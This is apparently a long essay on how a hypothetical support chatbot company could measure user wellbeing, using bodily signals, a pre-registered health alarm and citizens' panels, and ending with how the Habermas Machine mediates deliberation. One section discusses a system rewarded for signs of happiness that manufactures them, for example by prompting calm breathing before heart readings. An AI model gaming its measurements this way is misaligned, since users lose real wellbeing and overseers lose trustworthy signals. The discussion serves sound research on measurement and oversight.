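Hibbard's first design would have learned to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that faces reveal emotions. It reports a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only 19 per cent of emotional events on average. The intensity of the expression correlated at 0.32 with other measures of the emotion. That is better than chance, but a system that relied on the expected face would miss about four emotional events in five. Most studies did not report how often the face appears without the emotion, so nobody knows how many false detections the system would make.

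Smiles also depend on who is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers looked at judo fighters who had just won for the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 fighters smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone. In the other, 25 of 119 did. A chatbot user alone with her phone may be happy without smiling.

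Even professional actors who are trying to convey an emotion vary a lot in their expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability.

The involuntary signals do no better at telling emotions apart. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, breathing and sweating. They found no pattern specific to any one emotion. Happiness and sadness had strikingly similar effects:

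| Average rise from baseline, in standard deviations | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Breathing rate | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Skin conductance response | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Siegel and colleagues also trained classifiers on combinations of signals, to look for patterns that no single signal would show. The classifiers identified the right emotion 31.5 per cent of the time. A defender of bodily signatures could argue that film clips in a laboratory evoke weak emotions, and that clearer patterns would appear in real life. Researchers can now test this with wearable devices.

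### Wearables and brain recordings

Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, tested whether a smartwatch's pulse sensor could detect intense emotion in daily life. They trained a model on more than two million ten-second recordings from 22 people, then tested it on 24 others, who had answered "yes" or "no" 3,066 times when asked if they had just felt an intense emotion. Their score, F1, combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Versions of the model scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on people whose data they had not been trained on, while random guessing scored 0.46.

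The sensor was working, since the model classified people as moving or still from the same kind of recording with a score of 0.88, against 0.49 for guessing. Training a separate model for each person on that person's earlier answers raised the score for emotion to 0.54, against 0.49 for guessing on the same data. The improvement was statistically significant but small.

Singh and colleagues found much more variation across 19 datasets of pulse and skin conductance. Four of these came from daily life and used people's own reports for comparison. The table shows the best score for telling pleasant from unpleasant states.

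| Recordings | People | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional experiences over five days | 88 | 0.94 |
| Stress among hospital nurses | 15 | 0.62 |
| Diaries of people with alcohol use disorders | 11 | 0.47 |
| University life over 13 weeks | 44 | 0.41 |

Each figure is the best result from the many models the researchers tried, so a company that had to choose its model in advance should expect lower scores. The high score for the first dataset is encouraging, but a company can't tell from the spread of scores which of these groups its own users would resemble.

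High scores can also come from a flaw in the test. In many EEG studies, everyone watches the same videos and the researchers assign one emotion to each video. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) points out that a model can then score well on a new person by recognising which video is playing. The published accuracy mixes reading emotions with recognising videos, and the usual test cannot separate them.

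Brain scans have the same difficulty with valence. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* built models from functional MRI recordings of people watching films. The arousal model also worked for different people watching different films, but the researchers found no pattern for valence that carried over. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* tested an existing decoder of negative feeling on 730 people. Its output rose by 0.69 standard deviations when people had an unpleasant emotion. When they then reinterpreted the situation to feel less bad, the output should have fallen, but it rose by another 0.15.

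### From a feeling to a life

Even a perfect measure of someone's momentary pleasure would not show how her life is going. Nina might feel pleasure whenever the chatbot replies and still be losing her friends. Arousal when she opens the app does not show that she enjoys it either, since people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could come to want an AI more while liking it less. The slower signals look more promising because they accumulate over months of a person's life.

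Lawes and Eid (2024), in *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health*, found that hair cortisol, the obvious bodily signal to try, was generally unrelated to three measures of wellbeing. The study followed 726 working-age people in Germany who had registered as jobseekers. Every three months for up to a year, participants sent in hair samples, which were used to measure their cortisol over the previous three months. They also reported their momentary happiness, life satisfaction and *eudaimonic wellbeing*, which covers things like purpose, personal growth and good relationships. People with more cortisol were not less happy than others, and a person's wellbeing did not reliably fall when their cortisol rose.

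Earlier studies had linked positive feelings to lower cortisol in saliva, but cortisol in saliva mostly reflects a person's situation that day. In Lawes and Eid's study, the only health measure correlated with wellbeing was people's rating of their own health, which is also a subjective judgment.

Other slow signals show weak or patchy links:

- Among 74 people studied by Weckesser, Dietz and colleagues (2019), in *The psychometric properties and temporal dynamics of subjective stress*, weekly reports of everyday hassles had a correlation of 0.27 with hair cortisol. Two standard stress questionnaires did not significantly predict it.
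- *Subjective well-being and month-long LF/HF ratio among deskworkers* used webcams to record the pulse of 169 people at work for four weeks. One measure of heart-rate variability differed between people who scored high and low on flourishing, but not between those with high and low life satisfaction.
- Murakami, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Rate Variability*, also found a link with eudaimonic wellbeing, in 49 young adults.
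- In 4,648 older Americans, Hladek, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Greater Subjective Well-Being Associated With Lower Inflammatory Proteins*, found less inflammation in those with higher wellbeing, even after adjusting for chronic disease and body mass. They measured everyone once, so the direction of the effect is unclear.
- *A meta-analysis of longitudinal studies on the interplay between sleep, mental health* found that better sleep in adolescents went with higher wellbeing later, with a correlation of 0.18.

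A correlation of 0.18 means that sleep accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences between people in later wellbeing. This is far too little to justify overruling what Nina says about her own life, though an average over thousands of people might still be informative.

### The signal learns its meaning from reports

To interpret a pulse reading, researchers compare it with something else, nearly always a judgement. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (2026), a survey of studies using wearable sensors, notes that these studies use subjective scales as the ground truth for testing the sensors. Barrett and colleagues explain that researchers who study faces also rely on judgements, because more objective measures, such as autonomic changes, cannot reliably tell one emotion from another.

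The chatbot company could defeat the purpose of the bodily signal by recalibrating it on current users. Suppose that before launch, people with a certain pattern of sleep and heart rate typically rated their lives at 4. Two years later, users with the same pattern rate their lives at 6 because they give validation more weight. If the company recalibrates the signal on these users, it will read the pattern as a 6. The signal will then match users' ratings, which will look like independent support for the new weight even though the company has copied the users' standard into the signal.

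Labels from other sources bring in other people's standards. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how scientists start with a set of emotions and choose films or music they expect to evoke them, so a classifier trained on the resulting labels learns the researchers' categories. These labels also transfer poorly. In Singh and colleagues' tests, models trained on what a stimulus was supposed to evoke scored at best 0.63 on people's own reports. Models trained on expert annotations reached 0.76, but experts have their own standards, and some use chatbots, which may have influenced those standards.

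The best reply is to calibrate the signal before exposure and not update it afterward. The signal would still score the pattern as a 4, and the company would see a two-point gap between the bodily signal and the self-report. This preserves the old standard, along with the doubts about whether people should still be held to it. It also conflicts with what makes the signals accurate. Kunc and colleagues did better than chance only by using each person's own answers, and they suggest working out how much recent data to include so that a model stays matched to the person's current state. They give the example of someone who rates finding five dollars as completely positive and later gives a lottery win the same score. Updating makes sense for detecting what someone feels today, but an updated signal follows the person's changing standard and so can't serve as a fixed reference.

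Freezing also has a practical drawback. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) notes that the patterns linking signals to states shift over time in long-running deployments. People age, start new medicines and buy new watches, so the company would again need a comparison group.

### Bodies get used to things

If someone hears the same loud tone repeatedly, her skin conductance response shrinks. A smaller response to the twentieth flattering message therefore doesn't show that the flattery matters less to her life. If each repetition cut the response by 10 per cent (an invented figure), only 12 per cent would remain after 20. To keep the signal high, a system would have to keep finding something newer or stronger.

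Bodily reactions to harm can also fade while the harm continues. A user who has been lonely for a year may react less to an empty weekend than she did at first, and a company measuring her skin conductance might conclude that her loneliness had passed.

The company could use slower measures, because some strain builds up even as momentary reactions fade. Lawes and Eid note that a normal stress reaction is limited in time, whereas persistent cortisol output under chronic stress is associated with heart disease, obesity and type 2 diabetes. This is a reason to track long-term health, but it doesn't justify using hair cortisol to measure wellbeing, given their findings. The company could also test for adaptation directly by playing users and non-users the same unfamiliar sounds every few months. If users respond less only to the chatbot's messages, they have probably got used to them. If they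 respond less to everything, something more general has changed.

### Producing the signal without the wellbeing

Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could manufacture the signs. In his 2003 reply, Hibbard compared the machine to a baby, whose simple values about warmth, milk and smiles grow into a rich attachment to its mother as it learns about the world. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder. He also argued that the objection would count against any definition of values tied to something observable.

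Hibbard's comparison assumes what it needs to show. A tape recorder would be no use to him because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, but a system rewarded only for the sound has no such reason to refuse the recording. His second point is fairer, since self-reports are also observable and a system can manipulate them too. But then bodily signals have no advantage over self-reports in resisting manipulation.

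A chatbot could improve a user's bodily signals without drugs or dolls. It could suggest slow breathing just before a heart reading, tell a joke when the camera is on, or ask for a measurement only when the user is already calm. The breathing exercise might do her some good, but none of these would restore a lost friendship.

The obvious defence is never to train the chatbot on the signal, and to let only a separate team see it. This helps a great deal, but if the company drops every version that produces bad readings, it is still selecting for versions that produce good ones, including any that do so for the wrong reasons. The team can limit this by checking rarely and keeping its choice of signals secret.

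### An alarm for when reports and health part

The evidence doesn't support using bodily signals to set the weight on validation or to correct an individual's rating, but the company could watch for a growing gap between what users report and how healthy they are, and treat it as a reason to investigate. Such an alarm should catch cases like Sen's widows near Calcutta, who hardly ever described their health as poor. It would rely on long-term indicators like sleep and inflammation, which matter for people's health whatever they think of their lives. The company would fix the indicators, their weights and the alarm threshold before anyone used the chatbot.

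In an invented example, a random half of willing customers again wait a year for the chatbot. Each month the company measures 400 new people from each half and combines their sleep and other indicators into a health index with a standard deviation of 1. The alarm goes off if users report clearly higher wellbeing than the waiting group but their average health index is at least 0.14 lower. With groups of this size, chance alone produces a health gap that large in about 2.4 per cent of months.

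Over 12 months, that adds up to a 25 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Suppose the company tests 100 versions of the chatbot this way, reported wellbeing rises with all of them, and ten of them lower users' health index by 0.20. The company would flag almost all of the ten, along with about 23 of the 90 harmless versions, so most alarms would be false. If it requires a gap in two consecutive months, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.6 per cent a year. It could then expect fewer than one false alarm among the 90 and would still detect nearly all of the harmful versions.

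Smaller harms would go undetected. If wellbeing as a whole fell by 0.20 standard deviations, as social satisfaction did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, and sleep tracked it with a correlation of 0.18, sleep would worsen by only about 0.036 standard deviations. The company would need around 12,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this in a given month. If users' standards changed while their health stayed the same, no sample would be large enough to detect the change. The absence of an alarm is therefore very weak evidence that the criterion is sound.

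When the alarm goes off, the company should postpone the refit and look for a cause. Users may be staying up late to talk to the chatbot and enjoying it, or the waiting group may have bought better mattresses.

### What the law allows and what privacy costs

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who offers the support chatbot to staff normally could not let it infer their moods from their faces or pulses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so the definition doesn't cover guessing mood from the words a person types.

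Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. The trade publication Biometric Update lists it among the systems that could count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment. The EU has delayed these duties, and the law firm Cooley reports that legislators adopted the final text of the change on 29 June 2026. Another firm, VdA, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Anyone who uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. VdA treats this duty separately from the postponed ones, and the original Act set its date as 2 August 2026.

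An alarm based on sleep and blood tests might avoid the rules on emotion recognition if it never infers what anyone feels. It would still use health data, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, and the company would normally need users' explicit consent.

Many people will refuse to have their bodily signals measured. Of the 2,449 people in the panel that Lawes and Eid drew on, only 726 sent in a usable hair sample, and some of the rest couldn't take part because their hair was too short or they took cortisone. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with heart disease, mental health disorders or a body mass index of 30 or more, and warn that pulse sensors can work less well on darker skin. A support chatbot's users are going through a bad time, so many of them may belong to groups nobody has tested the sensors on.

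People who agree to share their bodily signals may reveal more than their mood. The pulse recordings that failed to show intense emotion in strangers did show whether they were moving, and Kunc and colleagues warn that such systems could be used for surveillance. The alarm needs only group averages, so an outside laboratory could hold the individual readings, send the company two averages a month, and then delete the readings.

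## Using a citizens' panel

A bodily alarm can make the chatbot company stop and investigate, but it can't settle how much weight validation deserves. That is a value judgement, which each user has so far made alone. The company could instead convene a *citizens' panel*, a group chosen largely by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and gives a judgement. Nina might sit next to a retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot. If she gave a 6 to a woman who feels well heard but rarely sees a friend, and he gave the same woman a 4, they would have to explain their scores to each other.

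### How public bodies have asked what wellbeing is

From November 2010 to April 2011, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a national debate on what its new wellbeing measures should cover. According to ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011), the debate included 175 events with about 7,250 people and drew 34,000 responses. When people chose from a ready-made list, they most often picked health, relationships, job satisfaction and economic security, and the environment. In free-text answers, they wrote about religion considerably more than ONS had expected, and when they mentioned the environment, they mostly meant green space near home.

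Anyone could take part, and ONS warned that the findings did not necessarily represent the population. A list of topics also doesn't show how to weigh one against another. The chatbot company already knows that people value both friendship and feeling heard, but the list wouldn't help it choose between them when they conflict.

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, argue that people should help design the measures that others will apply to them. Wellbeing is a *thick concept*, which both describes and evaluates, so nobody can measure it without making a value judgement. If researchers make that judgement alone, they risk imposing their own values through a measure that governments will act on.

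Alexandrova and Fabian tried their approach with Turn2us, a UK charity that helps people in financial hardship and wanted to know what "thriving" means for them. They first surveyed users of the charity's services and received 1,550 responses. A working group, with equal numbers of people who had experienced hardship, charity staff and academics, then held 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a draft theory. Twelve more people with experience of hardship reviewed the draft at a workshop, where they mostly changed its wording, and a second survey asked the charity's newsletter readers to endorse the result. When Alexandrova and Fabian published, the group had an agreed account of thriving and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale.

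Their model relies on lived experience above all to define the concept. This is a problem for the support chatbot, because the people with the most experience of it are also those whose standards it may have changed. Leaving them out would let other people decide what is good for them, but if they decide alone, the company will probably arrive at 0.60 again. A panel of people with different levels of exposure to the chatbot is a compromise.

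The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, had a standing panel called the Citizens Council. Its members were broadly representative of UK adults and discussed questions set by NICE in the style of a citizens' jury. In 2014 they considered which values should guide trade-offs between equity and efficiency. They chose values based on fairness, including collective responsibility, a right to health and welfare, dignity and humanity, and NICE said their conclusions would inform an update of its principles. But these values don't specify how much health to give up for a given gain in fairness. To get a weight on validation, the company has to ask a narrower question.

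### Framing the question

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls the question put to a panel its *remit*. The company could ask members whether they accept a criterion that gives validation a weight of 0.60. It would get a clear answer, but a "no" wouldn't show whether they would accept 0.50, and few people intuitively understand what such a weight means.

Alternatively, members could rate the company's fixed cases. The company could then work out their weight in the usual way and compare it with the weights of users, non-users and the archive. But people who only rate cases can't object that every description leaves out something important. An open question, such as what a chatbot should look for when it judges how someone is doing, would let them do so. The answers are hard to turn into a number, so the company could ask the open question first, then have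 members rate the fixed cases, and finish with a vote on the criterion.

The company must also decide whether members write the criterion or choose from a shortlist. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose three AI *constitutions* (documents setting out the values a model should follow) from submissions by AI companies, research organisations and the public. Choosing requires no drafting skill, and experts can test the options before the vote. But members can choose only what somebody else thought worth submitting, so if the shortlist were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the bus driver would have no way to argue for 0.20.

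### Drawing members by lot

Choosing panel members by lottery prevents the company from hand-picking them and gives the keenest volunteers less influence than they would have in an open debate. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a recent panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries, who met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations.

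People can refuse an invitation, though, and those who accept may be unusual. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a weekend of online discussions about how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that a polling firm interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third were interested. The firm invited 3,974, and 1,545 took part.

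The participants may have been unrepresentative in their exposure to AI. Chang and colleagues describe them as highly representative, and weighted the results to match each country's adults on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But about 60 per cent of the Americans had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. Most of a year later, in the summer of 2024, Pew found that only 33 per cent of US adults used chatbots. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that chatbot users were more likely to join an online survey panel, or to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

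Some organisers deliberately exclude unexposed people. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, collected principles for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans. They screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter makes sense for questions about how a chatbot should behave, but people can judge whether a woman who rarely sees her friends is doing well without knowing about chatbots. For a wellbeing criterion, the filter would also remove the people closest to a pre-exposure baseline.

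The company should therefore ask people about their exposure to the chatbot before it draws the names, then decide how many users and non-users to include. A panel that mirrors the population gives every citizen the same chance of a seat, while one with equal numbers of users and non-users prevents either group from outvoting the other. A panel of only non-users would be the least influenced, but it would be disproportionately old and would exclude everyone the chatbot serves.

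### A gap between users and non-users

Suppose a panel of 100 has 70 regular AI users and 30 other people. In a private vote before any discussion, 60 per cent of the users and 40 per cent of the others accept the criterion with a weight of 0.60 (all these figures are invented). The table shows how the result would change with a different mix of the two groups if each group's acceptance rate stayed the same.

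| Panel | Users who accept | Others who accept | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 users, 30 others | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| 50 users, 50 others | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 30 users, 70 others | 18 | 28 | 46 |

Whether the criterion passes, ties or fails depends on who is on the panel. The company therefore needs to set the panel's makeup before it knows how people will vote, and to publish the result for each group as well as the total.

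The 20-point gap between the groups looks large but is very uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 70 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.107

or about 11 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. A single panel like this would detect a true gap of 20 points less than half the time.

With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 5 points and the interval narrows to between 10 and 30. Many panels are smaller. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event with 202 participants from across the United States. Even if they were split equally, the standard error would be about 7 points. A panel of 400 is feasible, though. The American part of Meta's forum had 393 people, roughly 234 who had used a chatbot and 159 who had not, which would also give a standard error of about 5 points.

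These calculations assume that people vote independently, so the company should hold this vote before they talk.

Even a precisely measured gap between users and non-users would not show that AI had caused it. Users are younger than non-users, and at Pew's rates of use, age alone would produce a gap of about 9 points if 65 per cent of people under 50 accepted the criterion but only 35 per cent of older people did. Even among people of the same age, users may have cared more about feeling heard before they started using a chatbot. AI may also have influenced non-users second-hand, which would hide part of its effect.

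A better test would draw 200 members from each half of the company's randomised launch trial. A clear gap between the halves would be good evidence that the chatbot had changed people's judgements. The test would still cover only one year with one product, and it would miss any influence that other AI systems had already had on both halves.

### Briefing the members

Members need to know how the chatbot works, what it does to users and what the weight controls. Whoever chooses the evidence they hear can steer their verdict without lying. For example, a company could invite an engineer to explain the chatbot and a psychologist to explain the benefits of feeling heard, but nobody who studies friendship.

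In Meta's forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. Members received arguments for and against each proposal, and their discussion groups agreed on questions for the experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a similar forum on AI agents, held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on it. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered members' questions as experts. Outside checking is better than none, but members should also be able to question people who had no part in approving the briefing.

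The chatbot company could ask one advocate of a low weight and one of a high weight to approve the briefing and to name the same number of experts each. It could also let the panel call its own witnesses. A short briefing is easier to follow, but the organiser has to decide what to leave out. The Social Agency, a contractor that ran four workshops for NICE, said its core challenge was making a highly technical subject accessible.

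Taking part can also expose members to AI. Between surveys taken before and after Meta's forum, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country. In the United States it rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent, so nearly three in ten of the American participants who had never used a chatbot seem to have tried one. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, by 4 to 9 points.

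The company could ask non-users not to try a chatbot until they have voted. But they would then have to judge a life that includes a chatbot without knowing what using one is like. Giving a demonstration to a random half of the non-users would show whether this inexperience affects their votes.

### How far people move, and whether they stay there

Discussion can change opinions noticeably within a weekend, but the size of the change varies. In Meta's forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose by 10.6 points in Spain and 7.6 points in Germany (from 31.3 to 38.9 per cent), but by only 0.1 points in Brazil.

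Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who hadn't. The two groups had broadly similar views, but where they differed, non-users were generally more cautious. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, most of these gaps had narrowed because each group had moved towards the other.

The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without taking part in discussions. This helps to separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway. But 74 per cent of the people assigned to the control group completed the study, compared with 39 per cent of those invited to the discussions, so some of the difference between the groups could come from who chose to take part.

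Changes of opinion don't always last. In late 2019, an experiment called America in One Room brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters to discuss five major political issues. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants became more moderate in the short run but eventually went back to their old views. But Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports large effects on turnout and voting behaviour nearly a year later.

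At a later event in the series, on democratic reform, the share of Republicans who supported online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend. Three months later it was 38 per cent, so less than half of the gain remained.

A verdict may fade even if it was right, because people may forget good arguments or go home to friends who never heard them or, like Nina, to a chatbot. If she gave validation a weight of 0.40 at the end of the panel and 0.55 three months later, the company couldn't tell from those numbers which judgement was better. It should decide in advance that the vote at the end counts, then survey members again later to find out how long the effect lasts. One panel is also unlikely to change how millions of users judge their lives, so ordinary relearning would keep moving the criterion back towards users' standard.

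### Errors that everyone brings into the room

Discussion corrects errors best when they differ from person to person. If one member assumes that the isolated woman is housebound and another assumes that she has just moved to a new city, they will soon find out that they are rating different lives.

If most members share an error, there may be nobody to point it out. Suppose 70 of them have come to think that a friend who takes a day to reply doesn't care. Each will hear dozens of people agree and may leave more confident. The briefing probably won't point out the error either if its writers use chatbots and think the same.

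A narrowing gap doesn't show that anyone has corrected an error. Suppose users arrive with a weight of 0.60 and the others with 0.20. If everyone moves towards the average, a panel with 70 users and 30 others will settle at 0.48, and one with 30 users and 70 others at 0.32. Both panels will reach agreement, but their answers will depend on who was invited. The narrowing in Meta's forum could have come from averaging, good arguments or both.

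The company can test for averaging by running several panels and randomly varying the share of users in each. If the panels all end up near 0.35, the arguments are probably having an effect. If the result rises and falls with the share of users, the company has learned little more than it could have learned from a survey. Even consistent results could contain an error that users and non-users share.

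Views from outside the panel can help with errors that its members share. The company could read out explanations that people gave for their ratings before the chatbot's launch, which may include a view that no current member holds. It should draw them at random from the archive so that it can't pick the most persuasive ones for the side it favours. Members may still dismiss them as old-fashioned, and will sometimes be right to do so.

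### Reaching a decision and recording dissent

If the panel has to reach consensus, members must take objections seriously, but a few stubborn people can block any change. Private ballots reduce the pressure to conform, but the company then has to choose how to combine them. If 70 members choose 0.60 and 30 choose 0.20, the mean is 0.48 but the median is 0.60. Using the median stops anyone from gaining influence by naming an extreme figure, but in this case the minority's votes have no effect on the result.

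Huang and colleagues used a rule that protects minorities. Participants voted on one another's statements online without deliberating, and software sorted the participants into two groups of people with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a random member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to get in.

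If the chatbot company applied this rule to users and non-users, its criterion would score only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. To pass, it would need about 85 per cent support in each group. The rule stops users from outvoting non-users, but it also usually keeps whichever criterion is already in place. If the company has already adopted 0.60, the rule would protect that influenced standard rather than the non-users it was meant to protect.

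*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping disagreements in the final document. Each provision would be classed as settled, contested or deliberately left open for later interpretation. To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and belong to a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals. The document would give the majority and minority versions equal standing, and the same body would write both so that the minority's version is drafted as well as the majority's.

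The chatbot panel might record a main weight of 0.50, a minority weight of 0.25 held mostly by people who hardly use AI, and each side's reasons. As AI use spreads, later panels will have fewer such people unless the company reserves seats for them. If the panels recorded only the winning weights, this change in membership would look like growing agreement.

In simulations, Beltoft and colleagues' process still worked when half the public acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberating body acted in good faith. This is reassuring about sabotage, but we can learn little from it about AI influence, because Nina isn't trying to corrupt the criterion and sincerely believes what she says about her friends.

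### From a verdict to something a model can learn

The simplest way to use the panel's judgement is to fit *w* to members' ratings of the fixed cases. This works because the chatbot's criterion has only one adjustable number. Training a large learned model would take far more ratings than 100 people could give in a few days, so the company might instead use the panel's ratings only to test the finished criterion.

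A panel can also produce written rules. Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers to follow written principles and then learns from AI judgements about which answers fit those principles best. After moderation, 275 statements from participants and organisers remained. The researchers kept the 95 ideas with the broadest support, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its own models, and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

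The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well in language and maths. However, the researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to resolve any conflicts between those principles.

The chatbot's weight concerns this kind of conflict between rules. If one rule favours replies that make people feel understood and another favours replies that help them keep their friends, the model has to decide how much each matters. Models may also interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Constitutional AI requires a model to interpret its rules both when it criticises an answer and when it judges which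 answer is better, and that this leads to inconsistent judgements.

Rubrics are more specific than general rules. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. The full set of criteria keeps conflicting views. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt and often reflects the dominant views, so the bus driver's objection might well disappear from it. On new answers, the rubrics matched an individual's preference a little over 60 per cent of the time and the group's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, so they predict a group better than an individual.

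The chatbot company should bring the result back to the panel, whatever form it takes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used the same participants' rankings to propose changes to OpenAI's rules for its models, but acknowledges that nobody checked the final proposals with them. Turn2us did ask people whether the finished theory was what they had meant. The chatbot company could show panel members how the new criterion scores several unfamiliar lives and ask them to point out any score that looks wrong.

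### Who runs the panel and who has to follow it

A company can use a panel for public relations if it pays for the panel, writes the remit and remains free to ignore the result. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge this danger in participatory work in general and offer no simple fix. It would help to have an independent organiser and to publish the remit and briefing before anyone votes. The company should also announce in advance how many panels it will run, so that it can't keep convening them until one approves 0.60.

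Whether the company can ignore the panel's verdict is a separate choice. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish levels of democratic power. At the lowest level above no power at all, a panel only advises. At the next, the company must implement the panel's decision unless it uses a veto process fixed in advance. Above that, decisions are binding, and at a higher level still, certain events automatically trigger a new panel.

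Most of the precedents are advisory. As iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains, NICE's Board assessed the Council's reports and decided how to use them. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes its survey suggested and deferred or rejected others. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released.

The case for binding decisions is that a company profits when users return, so it shouldn't have the last word on whether returning is good for them. But Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a flawed process can commit an organisation to a bad decision. A panel that can't rule out shared AI influence is a flawed process. The intermediate level seems best for now, with the company allowed a veto only for reasons it has published beforehand, such as finding that the result depends on the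 share of users. An automatic trigger would also be useful, because the company then couldn't avoid a panel when ratings of its fixed cases drift.

Nina might still ask why 100 strangers should decide what counts as a good life for her. She has a strong point on a life satisfaction theory of wellbeing, where her own verdict is what matters. The company can reply that it must give the chatbot some weight, and that a mixed panel has a better claim than a product manager to choose the default. It could also let each user switch to the minority's weight or set her own. But Nina would probably choose 0.60, and her chatbot would go back to reinforcing the standard it had taught her.

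## Letting an AI mediate the panel

Whoever runs the panel has to draw out quiet members, notice when Nina and the bus driver mean different things by "friend", and draft a text for the group to vote on. Good human mediators cost money and can work with only a few people at a time. An *AI mediator* is a system that does some of this work by summarising views, drafting group statements or facilitating the discussion.

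Public consultation can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Many rounds of consultation led to a ten-variable formula that doctors and patients widely praised, but this took 20 years. The paper describes the underlying problem as the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that wide participation, careful discussion and equal influence are hard to combine. A mass vote gives everyone an equal say but involves no discussion. An online forum lets everyone discuss, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' panel offers careful discussion and equal influence, but only to a few people.

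The chatbot company refits its criterion every few months and could hardly convene 100 people each time. An AI mediator might let it hold a panel at every refit, perhaps with thousands of members, but the company would then be using AI to run its check on AI influence.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons. It works like a mediator who visits each party in private:

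1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model, the *personalised reward model*, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winning draft. The machine repeats this process to produce several winners.
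5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the best of them to the earlier winner.

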